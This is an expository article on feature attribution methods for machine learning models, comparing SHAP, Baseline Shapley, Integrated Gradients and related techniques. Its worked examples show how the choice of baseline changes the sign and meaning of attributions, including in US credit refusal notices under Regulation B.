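SHAP adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among players, by treating the features as the players. We start from the baseline, switch the features to their values in the input one at a time, and record the change in score at each switch. A feature's change can depend on the order of the switches, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders. The changes within any one order add up to f(x) − f(x′), so the averages do too.

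For the product x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the first feature to switch changes nothing and the second raises the score by 1. Each feature comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets ½. Sundararajan and Najmi call this version, with a single fixed baseline, Baseline Shapley.

SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), starts instead from the model's average prediction. It reveals the input's features one by one and tracks how the expected prediction changes. A positive value therefore means that the feature pushed the prediction up from the average. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's value is its weight times its difference from its average. If the average client puts $80,000 into the first investment, the attribution for a client who puts in $100,000 is 1.05 × $20,000 = $21,000.

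The expected prediction also depends on what one feature reveals about another, so a feature that the model never uses can receive credit. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the model is y² and ignores a second feature, x. Nearly all the data have x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, so the average score is about 2.5. The explained input has x = 5 and y = 5, and scores 25. Since no other row has x = 5, learning x also reveals y, and the two features split the difference of 22.5 equally, at 11.25 each. The positive sign for x correctly reflects that learning x raised the expected score, but changing x would not change the model's output.

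The same thing happened with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of its ten features. SHAP with conditional expectations gave nonzero values to the seven unused features, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero. Many implementations avoid the problem by treating the features as independent, so that knowing one feature's value reveals nothing about the others.

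### The common form, and how methods share a joint effect

Despite their different procedures, Ancona and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion all have the form

φᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (an average or modified slope)

Integrated Gradients averages the slope as all the features move together. Occlusion averages the slope as feature i moves alone and the others stay at their values in the input. DeepLIFT replaces the ordinary slopes with its own ratios as it works through the network. The sign of each attribution therefore depends on the sign of the feature's difference from the baseline and the sign of the average or modified slope.

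Baseline Shapley also fits this form, since each switch is a move of one feature alone. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, work out both methods for models that contain x₁·x₂². Take that product at (2, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), so that the score rises from 0 to 18:

| Method | x₁: difference × average slope | x₂: difference × average slope | Sum |
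|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 2 × 9 = 18 | 3 × 6 = 18 | 36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 × 3 = 6 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 18 |
| Baseline Shapley | 2 × 4.5 = 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 18 |

The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂². Occlusion keeps x₂ at 3, so the slope is always 9. Integrated Gradients moves x₂ from 0 to 3 along with x₁, so the slope averages 3. Baseline Shapley averages the slopes at x₂ = 3 and x₂ = 0, which are 9 and 0, to get 4.5.

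Feng and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley give the same attributions for the product x₁·x₂. The methods differ on a product of powers such as x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂, which Integrated Gradients divides in proportion to the exponents and Baseline Shapley divides equally. At (2, 2), x₁ gets a share of 100/101 under Integrated Gradients and half under Baseline Shapley. In *Distributing Synergy Functions*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the proportional division more equitable.

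However, the exponents depend on how the data is recorded. If the second feature is stored as u = x₂², the model becomes x₁·u and Integrated Gradients gives 9 and 9 instead of 6 and 12. Baseline Shapley gives 9 and 9 either way, because it uses only the model's scores at combinations of input and baseline values. Those combinations can also be unrealistic. For a photograph and a black baseline, they are copies of the photograph with some pixels blacked out, while Integrated Gradients uses darker copies of the whole photograph.

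The minimum of two features is harder to divide. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives the whole score of 1 to the smaller feature, because raising the larger one has no effect anywhere on the path. Baseline Shapley gives each feature ½, because the minimum stays at 0 until both have switched. Sundararajan and colleagues call it somewhat subjective to prefer one answer. (For the input (5, 1), Sundararajan and Najmi print Baseline Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, and suggest that the second feature tries to lower the minimum. The correct values are again ½ and ½, so neither feature counts against the score.)

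This choice can affect the sign in a trained network. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on artificial DNA sequences, and one of its tasks was to detect whether two short patterns were both present. In some sequences that contained both, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gave a clear copy of one pattern a total attribution of zero or less, as if it didn't support the answer. A second DeepLIFT rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately and splits the credit for a minimum equally between its inputs. Using it in the network's fully connected layer corrected the error.

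Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley may disagree only modestly on ordinary tabular data. Feng and colleagues compared them on simulated data and judged the differences "not excessively big". They recommend Baseline Shapley mainly because it also works for models built from decision trees, which have no useful gradient.

### The case for contrasts as explanations

Sundararajan and colleagues base their case for contrasts on properties an attribution method should have, because they distrust experiments on attributions. If removing the top-ranked pixels barely changes the score, the attribution method may be wrong, the model may behave oddly, or the altered image may be unlike anything in the training data. They found no test that could separate these causes, so they ask for two properties that can be proved, both of which Integrated Gradients has. The first is sensitivity, which gradients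 lack. The second is giving the same attributions for networks that compute the same function, which DeepLIFT fails to do.

They also argued that it is the only method of its kind that treats interchangeable features alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) replaces those claims with four sets of requirements, each of which singles out Integrated Gradients within a class of methods. This makes Integrated Gradients a principled choice for someone who accepts one of those sets. Baseline Shapley has its own uniqueness proof, based on different requirements.

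Completeness matters most when people use the score as a number, not just to pick the most likely class. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that sets insurance premiums from credit data. A customer who asks why her premium is $300 above the baseline can get a list of amounts that add up to $300, a breakdown that a list of slopes can't provide.

Ancona and colleagues argue that multiplying a slope by the feature's difference from the baseline gives the effect of the feature's presence, which is usually what people want from an explanation. They consider this a better reason for the multiplication than the sharper attribution maps other researchers had noticed, since some of that sharpness may come from the image. They recommend slopes for finding out how to change an input to get a desired output, such as when looking for tiny changes that make a classifier fail. Shrikumar and colleagues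 go further and call the lack of a reference a limitation of gradients, since a slope at one point ignores how the score behaves over a range of inputs.

Researchers still rely on these arguments. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients to the units inside a network and cites completeness and the handling of saturation as its advantages over methods that use only the gradient at the input.

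The arguments are strongest for someone who wants to know why the score differs from the baseline's. For that purpose, attributing zero to the saturating model's only feature is wrong. But the sensitivity requirement is defined relative to a baseline, which a gradient doesn't use, so failing it isn't evidence that the gradient mispredicts the effect of a small change.

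## When the two signs agree and when they conflict

A linear model has the same slope wᵢ for feature i everywhere, so the baseline-oriented attribution (the contrast, for short) is wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′). This gives a simple rule for comparing the two signs:

sign of the contrast = sign of the slope × sign of (xᵢ − xᵢ′)

The signs agree when the feature is above its baseline value and conflict when it is below. If the feature equals its baseline value, the contrast is zero, whatever the slope.

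### One applicant, four cases

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this invented model, in which a higher score is better:

score = 0.05·income + 0.2·history − 0.03·use − 0.3·inquiries

Income is in thousands of dollars a year, and history is the number of years since the applicant first had credit. Use is the percentage of available credit that the applicant has drawn on, and inquiries are recent requests by lenders to see the applicant's credit record. The lender compares one applicant with a baseline applicant:

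| Feature | Applicant | Baseline | Difference | Slope | Contrast | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 50 | +10 | +0.05 | +0.5 | Agree |
| Credit history | 3 | 10 | −7 | +0.2 | −1.4 | Conflict |
| Credit use | 20 | 50 | −30 | −0.03 | +0.9 | Conflict |
| Recent inquiries | 4 | 1 | +3 | −0.3 | −0.9 | Agree |

The applicant scores 1.8 and the baseline applicant 2.7, and the four contrasts add up to the difference of −0.9.

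Credit history has a negative contrast, so in the usual vocabulary it contradicts a high score, even though a longer history would raise the score. An applicant who saw a blue bar labelled "credit history" might conclude that having one hurts, when the problem is that it is seven years shorter than the baseline applicant's. Credit use has the opposite signs. It supports a high score because the applicant uses 30 points less than the baseline applicant, but using more would lower the score.

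These conflicts can't occur in a linear model if the baseline is zero and no feature is negative, as in the investment example, because then no feature is below its baseline value. Captum uses a baseline of zero for Integrated Gradients if the user doesn't supply one. But if the lender first standardises the data, zero stands for the average applicant. This default can then produce many conflicts, because every applicant who is below average on some feature has a negative difference there.

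### Putting each case into words

It is easier to avoid mistakes by writing the attributions out as sentences:

| Feature | Correct, from the contrast | Correct, from the slope | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Earning $60,000 instead of $50,000 raised the score by 0.5. | Another $1,000 of income would raise the score by 0.05. | Another $1,000 of income would raise the score by 0.5. |
| Credit history | Having 3 years of history instead of 10 lowered the score by 1.4. | Another year of history would raise the score by 0.2. | Credit history counts against this applicant, so a shorter one would be better. |
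| Credit use | Using 20% of available credit instead of 50% raised the score by 0.9. | Using one more percentage point would lower the score by 0.03. | Credit use helps this applicant, so using more would help further. |
| Recent inquiries | Having 4 inquiries instead of 1 lowered the score by 0.9. | Another inquiry would lower the score by 0.3. | Another inquiry would lower the score by 0.9. |

The incorrect sentences about credit history and credit use get the direction wrong. Those about income and inquiries get the direction right but the size wrong, which is harder to notice.

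A correct sentence about a contrast needs two values of the feature, joined by "instead of". Someone who has only the number −1.4, without the baseline, can't write it. A sentence about a slope needs a starting point and a change. It also assumes that the other features stay fixed, but in practice they often change too. For example, opening a new credit card adds an inquiry, which lowers the applicant's score by 0.3 points, but it also increases their available credit. If that reduces credit use from 20% to 10%, the score rises by 0.3 points, back to where it started.

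### Years, months and reversed scales

Suppose the lender records credit history in months. The applicant has 36 and the baseline applicant 120, a difference of −84. One more month adds a twelfth of what a year adds, so the slope falls from 0.2 to about 0.017. The contrast is still −84 × 0.2/12 = −1.4.

| Rank by size | Slopes, history in years | Slopes, history in months | Contrasts, either unit |
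|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inquiries (0.3) | Inquiries (0.3) | History (1.4) |
| 2 | History (0.2) | Income (0.05) | Use and inquiries (0.9 each) |
| 3 | Income (0.05) | Use (0.03) | |
| 4 | Use (0.03) | History (0.017) | Income (0.5) |

When credit history is measured in months instead of years, its slope drops from second to last, although each applicant's score stays the same. Both slopes are correct, since twelve months at 0.017 each add up to about 0.2. But a month of history and a thousand dollars of income aren't equivalent steps, so it makes more sense to compare the effects of a realistic change in each feature. For this applicant, waiting a year adds 0.2 to the score, a $2,000 raise adds 0.1, and paying off enough debt to lower credit use by ten points adds 0.3.

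Months and years run in the same direction, so switching between them keeps the sign of the slope. Other equally natural scales run in the opposite direction and reverse it. If the lender records the percentage of credit left unused, the applicant has 80 and the baseline applicant 50. The slope is now +0.03, the difference is +30 and the contrast is still +0.9, so the slope and the contrast no longer conflict in sign. The same happens if the lender replaces the length of the credit history with the year in which it began. With 2023 for the applicant and 2016 for the baseline applicant, the slope is −0.2, the difference is +7 and the contrast is still −1.4, so the slope and the contrast are both negative.

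Whether the two signs agree depends partly on how the feature is recorded. Switching from credit used to credit unused reverses the slope's sign but not its meaning, because using one more point of credit is the same as leaving one point less unused. So "using more credit would lower the score" is safer wording than "credit use has a negative attribution".

### What converges in a linear model

Ancona and colleagues write that local and baseline-oriented attributions perform two different tasks "that only converge when the model is linear". Even then, the numbers need not be equal. They differ in the paper's own investment example, which is linear, and in the loan example even the signs differ.

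The remark is correct about what one can calculate. In a linear model, anyone who knows a feature's value and its baseline can multiply the slope by the difference between them to get the contrast, or divide the contrast by that difference to get the slope. For credit history, dividing the contrast of −1.4 by the difference of −7 gives a slope of 0.2. The division fails only when the difference is zero.

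Ancona and colleagues also identify a case in which baseline-oriented methods agree with one another. They call a method sensitive-n if, for every set of n features, the attributions add up to the change in score from removing those features together. Completeness is the special case in which the set contains all the features. They prove that the methods they compare, which include Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion, have this property for every n only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. In that case, all the methods give the same attributions. In the loan example, replacing both credit history and inquiries with their baseline values raises the score by 2.3, from 1.8 to 4.1. This equals the sum of the two contrasts, −1.4 and −0.9, with the sign reversed.

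An attribution method gives each feature only one number, so it cannot represent effects that depend on combinations of features. Some trained networks are nevertheless close to linear. Ancona and colleagues tested a shallow network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and found the methods equivalent. They concluded that each word contributed to the output independently of its context. On Inception V3, a much deeper image classifier, the gradient-based methods they compared were poor at predicting even the sign of a feature's effect.

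### Curved models

In a nonlinear model, the sign rule still works if we replace the slope with the average or modified slope from the common form described earlier. But that average can have a different sign from the slope at the input.

Take the earlier model f(x) = 4x − x² at x = 3, where the score is 3 and the slope is −2:

| Baseline | Score at baseline | Difference | Average slope | Contrast |
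|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +3 | +1 | +3 |
| 1 | 3 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −3 | +3 |

The score rises to 4 at x = 2 and then falls. Between a baseline of x = 0 and the input x = 3, it gains 4 and loses 1, so the contrast is +3. From a baseline of x = 1, it gains 1 and loses 1, so the contrast is zero. From x = 2 it only falls, so the contrast is negative. With a baseline of x = 4, the average slope has the same sign as the slope at the input, but the contrast has the opposite sign because the input is below the baseline, as in the loan example.

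For any baseline x′, f(3) − f(x′) = (3 − x′)(1 − x′), so the contrast is positive when the baseline is below 1 or above 3, and negative when it is between 1 and 3. The slope at 3 is −2 regardless of the baseline.

Suppose x is an amount of fertiliser and f(x) is the harvest. A farmer could use both the contrast of +3, which means that three units produced a better harvest than none, and the slope of −2, which means that slightly less than three would have been better still. The contrast of 0 for a baseline of 1 means that one unit and three units give the same harvest, but it is easier to misread as meaning that the amount of fertiliser is unimportant.

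The contrast and the baseline don't determine the slope here. The model g(x) = x has the same scores as f at 0 and at 3, so its contrast is also +3, but its slope is +1.

The two signs can agree because two reversals cancel. At x = 1, the slope of f is +2. With a baseline of 4, the difference from the baseline is −3 and the average slope between the two points is −1, so the contrast is +3. Both signs are positive even though the feature is below its baseline and the slope changes sign between the two points. Agreement between the signs is therefore not evidence that the model is close to linear.

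The linear rule remains reliable for features whose effect never changes direction. Suppose the lender builds a nonlinear model in which a longer credit history never lowers the score, whatever the other features are. The slope for credit history is then never negative, so a negative contrast from Integrated Gradients, occlusion or Baseline Shapley means the applicant's history is shorter than the baseline. The slope at the input may still be zero if the score has levelled off there.

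A model can also break the rule without being curved in any single feature. The score x₁·x₂ is a straight line in x₁ as long as x₂ stays fixed. At the input (2, 1), the slope for x₁ equals x₂, which is 1. With a baseline of (0, −3), x₂ rises from −3 to 1 along the path of Integrated Gradients, so the slope for x₁ averages −1. The attributions are then:

- x₁ gets 2 × (−1) = −2.
- x₂ gets 4 × 1 = 4, because x₁ averages 1 along the path.

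The attributions add up to 2, the difference between the scores at the input and the baseline. So x₁ gets an attribution of −2 even though it has a positive slope and is above its baseline value. Occlusion with the same baseline values gives x₁ an attribution of +2, because it changes only x₁ and leaves x₂ at 1. Setting x₁ back to 0 would lower the score from 2 to 0, so the −2 should not be read to mean that this change would raise the score.

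### Leaving out the multiplication

Without the multiplication by the difference from the baseline, the attribution is just an average slope, which might seem local. Iselborn and colleagues call such attributions pseudo-local and use them to check whether a measure of explanation quality favours one kind of method. By default, Captum's Integrated Gradients multiplies the average slope by the input minus the baseline. Users can turn this off with the multiply_by_inputs setting, and the documentation calls the result "local attribution".

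This name is accurate for a linear model, because the average slope equals the slope at the input. In the loan example, turning the setting off would change the value for credit history from −1.4 to +0.2 and the value for credit use from +0.9 to −0.03. Both features would switch colour on a heatmap or bar chart, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

For f(x) = 4x − x² at x = 3, the pseudo-local variant of Integrated Gradients returns the average slopes in the table above, including +1 for a baseline of 0. A user who read +1 as a local attribution would expect a small increase in x to raise the score, but the increase would lower the score. A true local attribution wouldn't depend on the baseline.

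The variant also loses completeness. Its values have the units of a slope, so measuring a feature in months instead of years shrinks them just as it shrinks the gradient. The +1 is correct only as the average slope between 0 and 3, not as the effect of a small change at 3 or the total effect of having 3 instead of 0.

The variant can be informative for features that equal their baseline values. For the product x₁·x₂ at (0, 2), with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ zero because x₁ hasn't changed. The variant gives x₁ its average slope, which is 1 because x₂ rises from 0 to 2 along the path. Unlike the zero, this value shows that the model responds to x₁. For the same reason, the variant can give nonzero values to black pixels when the baseline is a black image.

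### Choosing reasons for refusing credit

Lenders in the United States have long used contrasts to explain individual decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or notify the applicant of the right to receive them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the rules in Regulation B, which it issues with an official commentary.

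The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the part of the commentary on these notices, describes two acceptable ways for lenders with a credit scoring system to choose reasons. Both identify the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average. The lender can use the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, or the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

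In a linear model, an applicant's score for a factor is wᵢxᵢ. Subtracting the group's average score for that factor gives wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ), where x̄ᵢ is the group's average value. This is the contrast with the group average as the baseline. Suppose the baseline values in the loan example are the averages for applicants who barely passed, and the pass mark is 2.6. The applicant scores 1.8 and is refused. The applicant got 0.6 points for credit history, against an average of 2.0, and −1.2 for inquiries, against an average of −0.3, so these two factors become the reasons for the refusal.

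The choice of comparison group can change the list of reasons. If all applicants averaged five recent inquiries, their average score for that factor would be −1.5. This applicant's −1.2 would then be better than average, so a lender that compared applicants with the whole group wouldn't give inquiries as a reason.

Under the commentary, lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant. They can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", so an applicant may learn which factor hurt them but not whether its value was too high or too low. But the reasons must relate only to factors that the system scored. A lender that used SHAP with conditional expectations could break this rule, because the method can give a nonzero attribution to a feature that the model ignores. The CFPB also advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help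 the applicant.

The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, but the changes don't appear to affect these methods. According to the agency's overview of the regulation, the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the final rule of April 22 concerned three other subjects:

- It removed the test under which a neutral lending practice could count as discrimination because of its effects.
- It narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying.
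- It restricted special purpose credit programs, which lenders set up for groups that would otherwise not get credit.

The proposed amendments, published in corrected form as the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), did not change the comments on choosing reasons. The law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) says the final rule is largely unchanged from the proposal and takes effect on July 21. On October 29, two organisations sued over the three changes (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026), but their challenge doesn't concern how lenders choose reasons either.

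In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), its guidance on refusal notices for credit decisions based on complex algorithms. *Circular 2023-03* (2023), which the CFPB's website now marks as archived, described the notices as a way to help consumers both understand a decision and take steps to improve their credit status.

A contrast explains the decision well but only partly helps the applicant improve. In a linear model, a negative contrast shows that moving the feature to its baseline value would raise the score. It doesn't show which change would be easiest, and changing a feature with a positive contrast may be quicker. The refused applicant needs another 0.8 points to pass. Gaining them through credit history would take four years, while an extra $16,000 of income would add them at once. Yet the notice would list credit history and leave out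 income, because this applicant already earns more than the average applicant who barely passed.

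## How the choice of baseline changes the sign

In the loan example, recent inquiries were a reason for refusal when the baseline was applicants who barely passed, but a point in the applicant's favour when the baseline was all applicants, even though the model and the applicant stayed the same. *Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) shows the same reversal in a trained network.

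They used 80 simulations of the climate from 1850 to 2100. Their network receives a map of one year's temperatures from one simulation, with 10,512 grid cells, and estimates the global average temperature for that year across all the simulations. Averaging across simulations mostly removes chance variation, such as El Niño, and leaves the effect of greenhouse gases, volcanoes and other outside influences. On simulations held back from training, the network's average error was 0.068 °C. Mamalakis and colleagues then explained a single estimate, 15.4 °C for 2022, with four baselines:

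| Baseline | Estimate for the baseline | Sum of attributions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | About 0 °C | +15.4 | Mostly positive, mainly between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average map for 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 | Positive over the Himalayas, eastern Asia and the northern Pacific, among other regions |
| Map for 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 | Small, strongest over the northern Pacific and Southern Oceans |
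| Average map for 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 | Negative over most of the globe, including the Himalayas and eastern Asia |

The 2022 temperature of the Himalayas raises the network's estimate relative to a nineteenth-century baseline and lowers it relative to a late twenty-first-century one. This is probably because the estimate rises with the temperature there, and 2022 was warmer than the first period and cooler than the second. With a baseline of zeros, the Himalayas barely stand out.

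Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, gave nearly identical maps whenever they used the same baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues think this is because the network is simple and the task is close to linear.

### What "supporting" means with each baseline

| Baseline | Meaning of a positive attribution |
|---|---|
| All zeros | Having this value instead of zero raised the score. |
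| Black image | This pixel's brightness, instead of black, raised the score. |
| Blurred copy | This pixel's difference from its surroundings raised the score. |
| Average input | Having this value instead of the average raised the score. |
| Example from a chosen class | Having this value instead of the example's value raised the score. |
| Sample of inputs | Having this value instead of the sample's values raised the score on average. |

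A baseline of zeros is easy to interpret only if zero has a suitable meaning for each feature. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give the example of a model that predicts health risks from blood sugar and other features. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, so it's a poor stand-in for "no information". A patient with a level of zero would get an attribution of zero for blood sugar, and a patient with a healthy level would probably get a negative attribution, because a healthy level is safer than a fatal one. Similarly, when a categorical feature is coded as 0, 1, 2 or 3, zero is just one of the categories.

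The same problem occurs with a black baseline, because a black pixel's difference from it is zero. Sturmfels and colleagues found that the black parts of a killer whale didn't show up in the attribution map for "killer whale". A baseline of any other single colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour.

Changing the baseline's colour can also reverse signs. Suppose pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a grey pixel has a value of 0.4 and a slope of 2 in a linear model. Its contrast is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 with a black baseline and 2 × (0.4 − 1) = −1.2 with a white one. In a linear model, switching from black to white reverses the sign for every pixel that affects the score and is neither fully black nor fully white.

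Sturmfels and colleagues describe several baselines that avoid a single colour. The maximum-distance baseline gives each pixel the valid value farthest from its own, so no pixel equals its baseline value. But because it compares dark pixels with white and light pixels with black, a positive attribution means that darkness helped at a dark pixel and that lightness helped at a light one. A red and blue map wouldn't show this difference. A blurred copy of the image is closer to the ordinary idea of missing information, but it gives more attribution to edges and fine detail, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours barely changes when the image is blurred. Random noise avoids this bias, but some input pixels will happen to match the noise and get almost no attribution.

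Mamalakis and colleagues consider the average input an especially informative baseline for scientists because it shows which departures from normal conditions mattered. But the average may not be a possible input. For example, if 60% of applicants own a home, the average value for home ownership is 0.6, though each applicant's value must be 0 or 1. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern for weather models, which learn from realistic states of the atmosphere and may behave oddly on an average state that never occurs.

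Choosing a baseline from a particular class or group narrows the comparison. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default, and explained why it gave one rejected applicant a score of 0.28. When the baseline was all applicants, the person's credit score, income and ratio of debt to income each had an attribution of 0.00. When it was accepted applicants only, the attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Positive attributions here are evidence for default, so all three features now counted slightly against the applicant. In a medical example, *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) explains predictions for older men by comparing them with either the general population or other older men. The second comparison largely removes the effect of being an older man and leaves what is unusual about the individual.

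### Averaging over many baselines

Some methods use a whole sample of inputs as the baseline. Expected gradients, for example, averages the Integrated Gradients attributions over many baselines, usually drawn from the training data. Merrick and Taly prove that several versions of SHAP are likewise averages of Baseline Shapley attributions, with one set of attributions for each reference input. The versions differ in how they draw the references. (The proof doesn't cover SHAP with conditional expectations.)

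In a linear model, averaging the contrasts over a sample of baselines gives the same result as using the sample's average as a single baseline, but in a curved model the two results may differ. For the earlier quadratic model at x = 3, baselines of 0 and 2 give contrasts of +3 and −1, which average to +1. A single baseline of 1 gives a contrast of 0.

An average can also hide contrasts with opposite signs. Merrick and Taly explained why a model gave a low score to a well-educated person when predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. They calculated attributions against many references and grouped together the references that produced similar results:

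| References | Share of the data | Average score of the references | Attribution for education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.15 |
| Group 2 | 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Group 3 | 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.06 |
| Group 4 | 28.0% | 0.31 | +0.08 |
| Group 5 | 2.1% | 0.67 | −0.47 |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.24 | −0.01 |

Education counted towards a high score in comparison with group 4 and strongly against one in comparison with group 5, but the overall figure of −0.01 makes it look as if education hardly mattered. Merrick and Taly recommend checking the spread of the attributions before relying on their average.

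The sign of an average can also depend on which references the software draws. In a model that predicts hourly bike rentals, 100 random references gave the hour of the day an attribution of −10 rentals (95% confidence interval −36 to 15). Using the full test set as references gave +3 (0.0 to 5.1). A user who saw only the first result would have read the hour as evidence against a high number of rentals. Yet at the time, the official software for KernelSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP, displayed a warning if a user supplied more than 100 references.

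### Experiments that compare baselines

Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on 1,000 photographs that Inception V4, an image classifier, had classified correctly. They removed the pixels with the highest attributions and measured how far the score for the correct class fell. A larger fall suggests that those pixels had influenced the score more. Baselines drawn from the training data and from uniform random noise did better than most others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the researchers removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a baseline can do well on this test partly because it resembles the method of removal.

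In another test, Sturmfels and colleagues covered a box around the centre of each attribution map. All the baselines performed similarly, and only slightly better than random maps, perhaps because the main object is usually near the middle of a photograph. They didn't name a best baseline.

Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, ran a similar test on five tabular datasets, including records of card fraud, spam emails and criminal defendants. They used Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP, replaced the features with the highest attributions with random noise, and measured how much the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell. No baseline was best in every case. Constant values, blurring, noise centred on the input and averages from the data were competitive, while uniform noise and the maximum-distance baseline often did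 little or no better than a random control.

Uniform noise did well on photographs but badly on tables. Haug and colleagues suggest that it produces unrealistic rows, and Merrick and Taly's income model shows how. The person whose prediction they explained had no capital gains, like more than 90% of the people in the data. A uniform draw over the possible amounts almost never gives exactly zero, so nearly every reference was an imaginary person with capital gains. Capital gains received an attribution of −0.79 with these references, far larger in magnitude than any other feature's, but −0.03 with references from the data.

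Constant values may have given good results because Haug and colleagues standardised the continuous features. If the constant was zero, this put the baseline close to the average input.

Neither experiment tested the signs. Sturmfels and colleagues plotted absolute values, and Haug and colleagues measured only how useful the top-ranked features were to the model. The article by Sturmfels and colleagues does not show that baselines of zeros and of average values can disagree on the sign for most features, although Sarpong and Commey credit it with that result. The climate maps and the income model are better evidence that signs change.

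### A baseline on the decision boundary

Other researchers have looked for a baseline that would give the sign a fixed meaning. *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that separates healthy people from Alzheimer's patients by features such as the volume of the hippocampus, a part of the brain. If a larger hippocampus moves a person towards the healthy class, the researchers want its attribution to be positive, and they want a negative attribution to indicate disease.

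They argue that a neutral baseline must lie on the decision boundary, where the classifier gives both classes a probability of 0.5. It should also lie among the real data and be the boundary point nearest to the input. Their search method starts from an example, checks which class the network predicts, and moves towards a random example of the other class. It repeats this, taking smaller steps as the probability approaches 0.5, until it reaches the boundary. After many searches, the user can pick the boundary point found nearest to the input.

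In a linear model, this baseline makes all the signs the same. Take an invented score for "healthy" of 3h − 4v, where h and v are two standardised brain measurements and the boundary is at a score of 0. A person with h = 1 and v = −0.5 scores 5. The contrasts depend on which boundary point serves as the baseline:

| Boundary point (h, v) | Contrast for h | Contrast for v | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
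| (0.4, 0.3), the nearest | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 | −4 × −0.8 = 3.2 | 5 |
| (0, 0) | 3 × 1 = 3 | −4 × −0.5 = 2 | 5 |
| (2, 1.5) | 3 × −1 = −3 | −4 × −2 = 8 | 5 |

The shortest path from the input to the boundary lowers every feature with a positive slope and raises every feature with a negative one. Each feature's difference from the baseline therefore has the same sign as its slope, so their product is positive. Both h and v receive positive attributions, even though increasing h would raise the score and increasing v would lower it.

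Morasso and colleagues know that the attributions come out positive and consider this an advantage. To recover the direction, they tell users to look separately at the two factors, the difference from the baseline and the average slope along the path, the second of which is the pseudo-local variant of Integrated Gradients. The direction of change they want for the hippocampus is thus given by the sign of the slope, not of the attribution. In a curved model, the attributions may not even be positive, because the average slope along the path can differ from the slope at the boundary.

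The evidence comes from artificial data, not from real patients, and the hippocampus example is only an illustration. The largest test used 2,500 simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 features carried information about the class. The attributions were all positive with the recommended baseline, but some became negative with a random one.

*FRInGe* (2026) takes a related approach. It treats "no information" as maximum entropy in the model's predictions, where every class is equally probable. With two classes, that is again a probability of 0.5 for each. Because its reference point is a prediction rather than an input, nobody has to choose a picture to represent the absence of information.

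### The argument that researchers neglect the baseline

In May 2026, Cui and Fan argued for the opposite approach, choosing the baseline input without regard to the output it produces, because it is easy to run a network on a chosen input but almost impossible to find an input that produces a chosen output. They therefore reject the Integrated Gradients paper's advice to check that the baseline's score is near zero. Users may choose any image as the baseline, but Cui and Fan recommend all zeros because they say people and models both judge a picture by its difference from black.

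Their strongest point is that some methods have a hidden baseline. They show that multiplying the gradient by the input is the same as running Integrated Gradients with one step and a baseline of zeros. Some methods multiply the gradient by a network's internal features instead of the pixels. ODAM, a method for explaining object detectors, implicitly compares those features with zeros, but nobody can identify an image that would produce all-zero features. When ODAM shows that a region raised the score, its users therefore can't say what image the comparison is with.

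This argument doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which has no hidden baseline. Cui and Fan use "gradient method" to mean the gradient multiplied by the input. Their claim that baselines are generally neglected is also too broad. It is true of the methods they criticise, but other researchers had been studying baselines in detail since 2017.

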